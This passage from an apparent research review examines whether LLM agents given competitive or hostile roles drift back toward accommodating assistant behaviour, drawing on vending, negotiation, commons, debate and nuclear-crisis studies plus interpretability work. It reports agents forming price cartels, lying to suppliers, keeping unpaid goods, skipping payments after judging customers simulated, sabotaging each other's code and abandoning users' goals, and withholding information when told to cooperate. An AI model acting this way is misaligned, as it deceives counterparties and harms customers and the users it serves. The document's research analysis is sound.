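In the bidding game, the agents cooperated successfully when given a longer prompt. The prompt still included the instruction to maximise one's own total, but added that everyone would profit if they all lowered their bids, set the goal of establishing "a low-bid cooperation state", and recommended punishing any opponent that took advantage. Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to the multi-round and non-zero-sum framing. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because an agent that cooperates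 after such advice is following its prompt and hasn't lost a competitive aim.

The agents' moves in the output game also suggest strategy rather than kindness. Both began at 5 units. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other had matched it by round five. When the researchers made the rival raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by raising its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the rival cut back sharply. Cooperation weakened as the game neared its end, and in the last round an agent made the selfish choice of 5.25 units. An agent that had simply become helpful would have no reason to retaliate or to stop cooperating in the last round.

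Yao and colleagues nevertheless give fairness a central role. They describe an agent as maximising its own profit plus θ times its rival's profit, with a penalty for unequal outputs. A selfish agent has θ = 0, and one that weights both profits equally has θ = 1. In round two, one agent made 4 units while its rival made 5. A little more output would have raised the agent's profit by 2 per extra unit and lowered its rival's by 5. Ignoring the penalty, an agent that considered only this round would stop at 4 if θ was 2/5. By round five, θ had reached 1 for both agents.

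But θ measures the agents' behaviour, not their motives. A selfish agent that expected its restraint to pay off later would make the same moves and get the same θ. One agent's stated reasoning in the bidding game is consistent with either a selfish or an unselfish motive. The agent noted that its profit had risen from 0.50 to 0.566 even though its opponent had bid more, then kept its bid low to invite the opponent to match it and equalise their profits.

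Yao and colleagues find further evidence of a concern for fairness in larger groups. Agents cooperated when they could see each rival's action but behaved erratically when they saw only the combined total, though they needed only the total to calculate their own profit. However, a strategic agent would also struggle without knowing which rivals were cooperating. Any concern for fairness also had limits, since the agents abruptly switched to selfish play when they valued the goods very differently.

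Firms that cooperate in this way do so at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round three. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers accommodated only one another, and they made more money by doing so.

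Agents don't always find the profitable form of cooperation, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the table above, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk to each other, and this sharply reduced their rewards.

### Car sellers who concede without getting anything back

The car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran are a better test of accommodation because each was a one-off sale, with no future rounds to justify a concession. A buyer and a seller, both using Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each side had private priorities. The researchers scored deals for each agent from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

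In some negotiations, an agent also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with instructions to use it as leverage, never give anything away for free, and leave the other side just enough to accept.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
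| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount (0.070) and the seller lost less (0.016). The safest conclusion is that knowing what the buyer wanted didn't help the seller.

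The scores appear to leave out failed negotiations, as they do in the study's second experiment. If so, counting each failure as 0 would lower the seller's average from 0.388 without the list to 0.314 when it was informed. The buyer would not gain on average, scoring 0.566 without the list and 0.561 with it.

The gap between the buyers' and sellers' scores exaggerates how soft the sellers were. Each score depends on the agent's own range of possible terms, and the seller's ideal terms were harder to get than the buyer's. For example, the seller ideally wanted 60 days to deliver the car, but the buyer couldn't accept more than 30.

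The sellers' concessions on individual features are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't recover the loss through a higher price. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the buyer gave way.

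With both models, sellers also tended to make offers in the direction they believed the buyer wanted. Buyers were accommodating too with DeepSeek-R1, but did the opposite with the other model.

Much of this looks like poor bargaining by agents that still had their aims. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment if the seller would give it $7,000 for its old car. The seller offered to include accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each asked for something in return, but neither responded to the other's proposed trade.

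The prompts may have made both sides more accommodating. They stressed the importance of reaching a deal and, from turn 16, told the agents to converge. Buyers and sellers received the same advice, so it doesn't easily explain why sellers conceded more. Assistant training might explain the difference, since selling resembles serving a customer. But the study has no baseline for the models' default behavior and doesn't show that sellers began firmly and then became more accommodating. It is therefore evidence that sellers were accommodating, but not that they drifted back to acting as assistants.

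### A shopkeeper with a generous boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a model with a commercial goal outside the laboratory. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs. The published system prompt told the model that its task was to "generate profits". Its customers were Anthropic employees, who could message it on Slack and enjoyed trying to make it misbehave.

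Claudius gave out many discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes. Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days.

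The return to discounts looks like reversion, but Claudius may also have lost track of its decision. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window, so Claudius had to rely on notes, and Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem.

Some of Claudius's mistakes had little to do with generosity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Accepting would have pleased the customer and earned about $85, so being too accommodating doesn't explain why it passed up the sale. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them at a loss.

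In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools, and put it under a second Claude agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, it told Claudius to get approval for every financial decision and never to accept a margin below 50%.

The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But while Cash denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have been in spite of the chief executive.

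The two agents also had trouble keeping to business. Staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night and had moved on to "eternal transcendence", congratulating each other on an ultimate, infinite achievement. Anthropic compares this to the state of mutual gratitude that copies of Claude Opus 4 reached in self-play. Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses.

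Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". More forceful prompts eventually reduced both the unwise discounts and the nightly rambling. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer was among the most effective changes, which suggests that carelessness had also been losing the shop money.

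It is unclear how much any one change reduced the discounts. Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts as well as adding Cash, and employees gradually grew tired of asking for deals, so any of these could have contributed. There was no second shop without a chief executive for comparison. The rise in refunds is also hard to interpret because the business was opening in New York and London, and more sales would probably mean more refunds even if Cash was no more lenient.

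The approval rate also doesn't show how many requests Cash should have refused, since some customers presumably deserved their money back. Anthropic gives only the overall ratio, so Cash may have been lenient from the first day or started strict and softened. It is also unclear whether Cash behaved as the model would by default, without a run in which the same model managed the shop with no profit target.

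### Vending agents in 2026

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found similar problems in other models running its real vending machines. The agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

In simulated businesses, newer models have been far less accommodating. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. The model has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. In a separate version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the following average balances from the solo test and describes how the models behaved in both versions.

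| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

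Opus 5.5 bargained in a way that Claudius never did. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price.

Astra earned the most without lying, so an honest agent isn't necessarily an accommodating one. Ruthlessness didn't guarantee a good result either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in five Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 4.8 may have expected to profit from the agreements, or it may just have been agreeable. A researcher could test which by offering it agreements that would clearly lose it money.

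An offer to cooperate can also be a competitive move. Reece (2026) quotes an account of an Arena game in which the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When its rivals agreed, it immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle to undercut them. A researcher who read only the first messages might have concluded that Sol had stopped competing.

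But a newer model can still bargain weakly. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' results, Claude Fable 5.2 haggled so little that it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It finished 12th with $9,628, while Gemini 4 Carbon made $16,484. Fable 5.2 also had trouble remembering things and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It suspected throughout that it was being tested and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. Andon Labs considers its reluctance to take risks only part of the reason for the poor result. Poor bargaining and caution explain the result better than drift from its assigned goal, since none of this shows that the model was trying to please its suppliers.

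We can't yet conclude that newer models have overcome the weakness seen in Project Vend, because the simulations differ from the office shop in other ways, including the strength of the instruction. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes a vending prompt with the instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance", which is much more forceful than asking the model to generate profits.

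The customers also differ. Claudius dealt with real people who kept pressing it for favours, whereas the benchmark's customers are simulated, and some models detect this. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A fairer comparison would put a current model in the same office, with the original prompt and equally persistent customers.

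Agents can also give way to one another on tasks unrelated to trade. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon began sabotaging each other's work, but many later agreed to a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

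In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers abandoned the goal their user had given them. The agents were still competing when they arranged the contest. One agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

The agents that lost may not have been too accommodating. They didn't deliver what their users had asked for, but more fighting could have left the program unusable for everyone. Anthropic's experiment assigned no payoffs to these outcomes, so it can't show whether giving way was a mistake. Anthropic argues that an agent in such a conflict should sometimes stop and let a human decide.

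## Opponents that keep to a hostile aim

In some experiments, agents keep blocking a deal or taking more than their share until the game ends. These results count against a general tendency to revert to cooperation, but only if the agents had a fair chance to soften. An agent that speaks four times, and receives a new instruction to be hostile before each message, has little chance to do so.

### Saboteurs in a six-party negotiation

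*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. GPT-4, now a very old model, played all six parties to a dispute over a building project. In one version, a company wants to build a sports zone on the Scottish coast and has to negotiate with an environmental group, a union, neighbouring cities, a ministry and a governor. Each party has secret scores for the options on five issues, with a maximum total of 100, and a minimum total it can accept. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which funds the project.

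In the standard game, every agent's prompt included an instruction to compromise. A greedy agent had to maximise its own score while still reaching a deal. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed than it could from any deal, and its prompt included a suggestion to isolate one party by backing proposals that party would oppose.

| Roles | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
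| Two greedy parties that would benefit from the project | 65% |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57% |
| Greedy company leading the project | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

The researchers ran each condition 20 times, so only the fall to 27% is clearly too large to be chance. A saboteur also made agreement harder whatever it said, because no deal could satisfy it. The other five all had to agree, whereas the standard game allowed one objector.

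The deals that agents proposed are better evidence. The researchers gave the same party different instructions and compared its proposals. When told to be greedy, it proposed deals that were better for itself and still fairly good for the group, but when told to sabotage, it proposed deals that were good for itself and bad for the group. The prompts never named a deal to propose, and the agents couldn't see each other's scores, so GPT-4 had to work out how to be obstructive. GPT-3.5 failed as a saboteur, but this may not have been because it was too cooperative, since it often proposed deals below its own minimum even when told to compromise.

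The greedy agents could be polite. One that played the environmental group thanked everyone for their efforts and offered to support the others on three issues it had no stake in, but kept pressing for the strongest environmental option. In another greedy game, the company's agent, which was told to compromise, proposed a final deal it had valued at 49, below its minimum of 55. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the same model could hold out or give away too much depending on its instructions.

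But the design helped the agents stay hostile. Before every message, the prompt restated the agent's incentive and included only the last six messages and the plan the agent had written on its previous turn. Each agent had only four turns, whereas Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, who found that personas with ADHD fade in conversation, took their first rating at turn 6. The negotiation also had no baseline for how agents behave by default, since the comparison agents were instructed to compromise.

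### A plan for every round

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) gave hostile agents even more support. Four agents share a resource, such as a fish stock, for up to 12 rounds. In each round they talk, then decide how much to take, and the resource collapses if they take too much. One agent follows an uncooperative strategy, such as greed, deception, threats or panic buying.

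| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

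Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their results by saying that groups of cooperative agents were perfectly stable over 12 rounds, while groups with one uncooperative agent collapsed within 1 to 7 rounds. However, only the two GPT models were perfectly stable without an uncooperative agent. Groups of Mistral 7B agents ruined the stock in the first round with or without one. A fifth of the GPT-5-mini games lasted all 12 rounds even with an uncooperative agent.

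The overuse figures cover the decisions of all four agents, not only the adversary's. If only the adversary overfished, and did so in every round, overuse would be 25%. The 77% for Llama 3.3 70B must therefore include a lot of overfishing by agents that were supposed to cooperate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the planning for the uncooperative agent. Before the game, it wrote five plans, each specifying how much the agent should take and what it should say in every round. It rejected plans that broke the rules or didn't fit the agent's strategy, then scored the others on criteria such as payoff, persuasiveness and how hard they would be to detect. The best plan went into the agent's prompt, and Claude revised the rest of the plan after each round. One greedy plan was to take 25 units in each of the first five rounds and the last 20 over the next two.

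An agent with such a plan doesn't need to hold on to an aim, because it can copy a number from its latest instructions. The researchers tested how much the parts of the planning process mattered, using GPT-4.1-mini and a composite score for the health of the system, where a fully cooperative group scores 100.

| Planning process | System health |
|---|---|
| One plan, with no selection or revision | 51.1 |
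| Best-scoring plan | 27.0 |
| Best-scoring plan after rejecting invalid ones | 23.0 |
| The same, revised after every round | 16.1 |

Most of the extra damage came from choosing a better plan before the game began. Revising the plan every round lowered the score by only another 6.9 points. But even the simplest version in this comparison had a plan for every round, and that support was probably responsible for much of the persistence. The experiment therefore can't show how long an agent would stay greedy with only a general instruction to be greedy.

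The collapse also ends the test early. With GPT-4.1-mini, the stock lasted 5.2 rounds on average, so the uncooperative agent had few chances to start cooperating. Some strategies also require the agent to change its behaviour. In one punishment plan, the agent takes 6 to 8 units for six rounds, then 40 in every round after another agent exceeds a limit of 8. A researcher who compared its early and late behaviour might mistake this planned change for persona drift.

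### Boasting and attacks without a hostile role

In other experiments, agents became hostile in manner without being told to be rude. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates with debates that only one agent could win. The competitive prompt said that the loser would receive nothing and "will be removed from the platform", but it still made the task the first priority and assigned no personality. The main group contained Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the debates were between different models, not self-play.

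A judge model rated four kinds of behaviour. These are the average ratings when the task was to write a short persuasive essay.

| Behaviour | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Inflammatory language | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Attacks on opponents | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Flattery | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

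The average of the four rose from 0.27 to 1.18, but only from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions with a definite answer. The fair judge, another model that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, reduced the hostility but did not eliminate it.

The ordinary debate is close to a default baseline because it used the same models and tasks without the threat. The competitive agents behaved much less like polite assistants, although nobody had asked them to boast or insult anyone. This is good evidence that an incentive to win can outweigh whatever makes a model courteous. But it doesn't show that the hostility lasted, because the comparison was between two kinds of debate and didn't track changes from early to late turns.

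Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents voted someone out after each round, and in that version they did measure change over time. In the essay debates, the rating for openly wanting to win rose from 0.05 in the first vote to 0.80 in the third, and the rating for scapegoating, or criticising a rival to save oneself, rose from 0.08 to 0.42. These increases, which run in the opposite direction to reversion, may reflect a change in which agents were voting. Claude Opus 4 usually went out first and Grok 4 second, so the later votes came mostly from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. If those two were more ambitious from the start, the average would rise even if no agent changed. The stakes also grew as the group shrank, which could have raised the ratings too.

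After the debates, the researchers told each model in turn that it had won and that it had lost, and asked how it felt about the others. When told they had lost, the four models praised their rivals in 91% to 97% of cases. They may have been returning to the assistant's manner once the contest was over, but by then praise could no longer hurt their chances. The losers were less generous in a larger group of ten models, where nine said in at least 88% of cases that another agent deserved the punishment more.

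### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested whether models would back down in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne used to rank them.

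Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. The models sometimes de-escalated, but only by being less aggressive.

Some scenarios warned that backing down would cause allies to defect, so standing firm may have looked like the sensible choice. Payne also suggests that the models may treat concessions as ruinous for their reputation, whatever the circumstances. Payne's study had no default baseline, such as a run in which the same model assessed the crisis as a neutral adviser.

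In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 was restrained through turn 18, when it announced a sharp escalation but took a much milder action. A researcher who had read only that far could easily have mistaken this restraint for a lost aim and judged GPT-5.2 too passive for the role. On the final turn, facing defeat, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but it may simply have reacted to the deadline.

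### Withholding help that costs nothing

An opponent that drifts back to its default may not become any friendlier if models sometimes compete even when instructed to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a game where ten copies of one model work at a company for 20 rounds. Each copy has two tasks at a time, and each task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping. In every round, all ten agents receive instructions to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

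A simple program that always requests what it needs, answers every request and submits finished work completes about 204 tasks. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, the researchers also automated half of the exchange. In one condition, the system sent all requests and the agents only had to answer them. In another, the system answered every request truthfully. The table shows output as a share of the program's.

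| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the smaller o3-mini, though both had the same instructions. When the system answered its requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were withholding information.

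The other evidence mostly supports this for o3. The agents recorded private thoughts each round, and 39% of o3's contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain for. When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for sharing, o3's output almost tripled, from 34 tasks to 100.

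The case against o3-mini is much weaker. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. Its output collapsed only when the system sent requests automatically, and it then failed to submit about 39% of the tasks for which it already had everything it needed. An agent that was merely unhelpful to others would still submit its own tasks, so o3-mini may have been overwhelmed by requests. The same problem could explain some of o3's poor result, since it submitted fewer than half of the tasks it could have finished in the normal game.

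The title's suggestion that capable models cooperate less also has little support. General ability and output were not clearly related across the eight models (correlation 0.16), and eight models are too few to detect a modest relationship.

Still, o3's behaviour suggests that an opponent that drifts from its role won't necessarily become helpful. Teams of o3 agents told to cooperate in this game complete only 17% of the possible tasks from start to finish. Suppose a researcher tells o3 to play a selfish colleague, and its team completes 15%. The role has then made almost no difference. Without the cooperative baseline, the researcher couldn't tell whether o3 was keeping to the selfish role or behaving as it ordinarily does.

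### What might make an opponent hold firm

The choice of model doesn't explain the differences between these results and those on softer agents, so something about the settings must matter. Claude Sonnet 4 paid $25 over budget for a hotel room in the Salesforce study and shared information freely with its colleagues, but it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further in 64% of Payne's games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best colleague in the company game and the most competitive debater in the Hunger Game. The following four explanations are hypotheses, because the experiments differ in many ways.

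An explicit score may help hostile agents persist, because it gives the model a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on its tone or personality. Incentives changed behaviour in two comparisons, where the threat of removal made debaters more aggressive and the bonus made o3 more helpful. But neither compared the same hostile role with and without a score. The hotel customers and car sellers also had scores, and many conceded anyway, so a score is not enough on its own.

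Choosing from a list of actions instead of negotiating in open conversation may also help a model keep to a hostile aim, because a decision to take 25 fish doesn't answer anyone's request. None of these studies compared the two formats in the same game, and there are counterexamples. The six-party negotiators talked freely and still pursued their aims. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), agents with selfish or cooperative personalities chose moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They tended to defect overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds passed. Cooperating may have been good strategy, as it was for the firms that Yao and colleagues simulated.

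Repeated instructions are a third possible cause. The six-party negotiators reread their incentive just before they spoke, and Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't test a saboteur that received its instructions only once. Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared plans with and without revision, but the agents had instructions for each round in both cases. Repeating an instruction isn't always enough, though. In each of the company game's 20 rounds, o3 read an instruction to cooperate, which it often ignored.

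Finally, the games may have been too short for agents to soften, and varying the length has given mixed results. In company games of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, o3 completed about 15%, 17% and 25% of what the simple program did. This might mean that it became more cooperative with time, but the 30-round result varied widely between runs. In the nuclear crises, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

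Claude Sonnet 4 provides the best evidence that a longer game alone doesn't make an opponent less aggressive. Its median peak escalation was about 850 with or without a deadline, and the open-ended games averaged 21.6 turns. But a peak can come early in a game, so this doesn't show that Claude was as aggressive on its last turns as on its first. A direct test would vary only the number of turns, keep the scores, actions and instructions the same, and compare the agent's moves with a default baseline throughout.

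## Explanations for the return to the assistant default

A model playing a gruff seller may sound like a helpful assistant by turn ten for several reasons. The prompt may have lost influence as the conversation grew, or training may have led the model to return to its usual manner. The model may also have picked up the manner of a polite buyer, or the software may have stopped sending the prompt. These explanations lead to different predictions about which roles fade and when.

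| Explanation | Which roles should fade | When they should fade |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gets less attention | All of them, kind or hostile | Gradually, as the conversation gets longer |
| Training pulls the model back | Mainly those that training discouraged, such as hostile ones | At any length, but not in a model without post-training |
| The prompt loses its authority | Any role that the system prompt no longer states | As soon as the prompt is gone |
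| The model copies its partner | Those unlike the partner's role | Sooner with some partners than with others |

A model may drift back to the assistant default because its prompt loses influence or because training pulls it back. Drift alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, since a model whose prompt has no influence left behaves as it would without one, which is as an assistant. Only the training explanation predicts that a hostile role should fade faster than a kind role equally far from the default. Both explanations could also be true, if a long conversation weakens the prompt and training determines what the model does next.

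### A shrinking share of attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, each of its many *attention heads* gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues define the system prompt's share of this attention as

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

where n is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t,i) is the weight on its i-th token when the context is t tokens long. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would have a share of 0.1 at t = 1,000 and 0.05 at t = 2,000.

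Li and colleagues tracked π(t), the share of attention that goes to the prompt, in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it fall steadily. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the agent's own words stay close to the prompt in the language model's internal representation, so they draw little attention away from it, while the partner's words can point in new directions. If the drops cause drift, how much the partner writes should matter more than how much the agent writes. A researcher could test this by keeping the total length fixed and varying how much of it the partner writes.

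As Li and colleagues acknowledge, these measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it decline together. The two were also measured in different models, as the main drift experiment used the much larger LLaMA2-chat-70B. Artificially boosting attention to the prompt made the agents follow it better, but a boost might help with any weak instruction, whatever had weakened it.

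*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) provides stronger evidence that prompts lose influence in this way. Xiang gave a model two prompts that differed by as little as one word, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal activity along the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α, the forgetting rate, was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, making the passage ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to cancel the dilution, the forgetting stopped or reversed.

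Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, but this bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths tested.

The experiments used small models from the Pythia and Qwen families. In the smallest Pythia model, the forgetting began early in pre-training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens. Pythia models have had no post-training, so a model can evidently forget its prompt without any tendency to act as an assistant. Xiang's theory predicts that the rate of forgetting depends on the model and the length of the prompt, not on how much two prompts differ, so a model should forget a hostile prompt at the same rate as a kind one of the same length.

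Conversations differ from these experiments because the model's earlier replies in the role stay in its context. If a seller has been gruff for nine turns, those replies can sustain the role even if the prompt itself has little influence left. Xiang suggests that information about a prompt survives mainly through the text already generated from it. The same process could speed up a reversion, because a seller that has written a few friendly replies then has a friendlier character to continue.

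Xiang's results also make the plateaus in π(t) harder to interpret. Some tokens attract a lot of attention while carrying little information about the prompt, so a steady share of attention doesn't guarantee a steady influence.

Conversation length can't be the whole explanation for drift, since Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' simulated students barely drifted when they answered fixed questions about school. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an explanation by Patel and colleagues that fits this result better. They argue that attention in language models has no equivalent of human executive control, the ability to focus harder on a task as distractions build up. If so, competing content weakens a role, and length matters mostly because longer conversations contain more of that content.

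### The Assistant Axis

If training created a default character, there should be some trace of it inside the model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each.
2. In every role, the model answered 240 questions, including how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
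3. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had fully taken on the role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over those answers to get one vector per role.
4. They also averaged the activity when the model answered the same questions as itself, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from this default average.

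The result is the *Assistant Axis*:

axis = mean default activity − mean role activity

The further a reply's internal activity extends in this direction, the more the model is operating as its usual Assistant.

Subtracting any two averages produces some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether this one was meaningful. They looked for the main way the roles differed, without using the default, and found a similar direction in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end. The researchers also changed the models' internal activity directly. When told to play a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but after the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade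 of experience.

This is good evidence that being the Assistant is a distinct internal state that affects how readily a model takes on other roles. Post-training seems to have built this state on helpful human characters that the model had already learned, and then added other features, such as being an AI. Lu and colleagues applied the axis to two base models, which had only been pre-trained, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing them toward the Assistant produced more descriptions of supportive professions such as therapist and consultant.

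The axis measures how far a role is from the Assistant, not how unkind it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A pull along this axis alone would therefore weaken both roles about equally, as a fading prompt would. If training weakens hostile roles in particular, another factor must be involved, such as an additional resistance to causing harm.

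Lu and colleagues show where the assistant default is and that moving toward it changes a model's behaviour. They didn't track an assigned role over a long conversation, so they don't show that a model playing an angel or a demon drifts back to the default.

### A role on top of the Assistant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model playing a role is still the Assistant underneath. They studied Gemma 3 4B as it answered users in its own voice, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy) or wrote a story. They separated the model's internal activity into *features*, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept or behaviour, then strengthened or suppressed individual features to see their effects.

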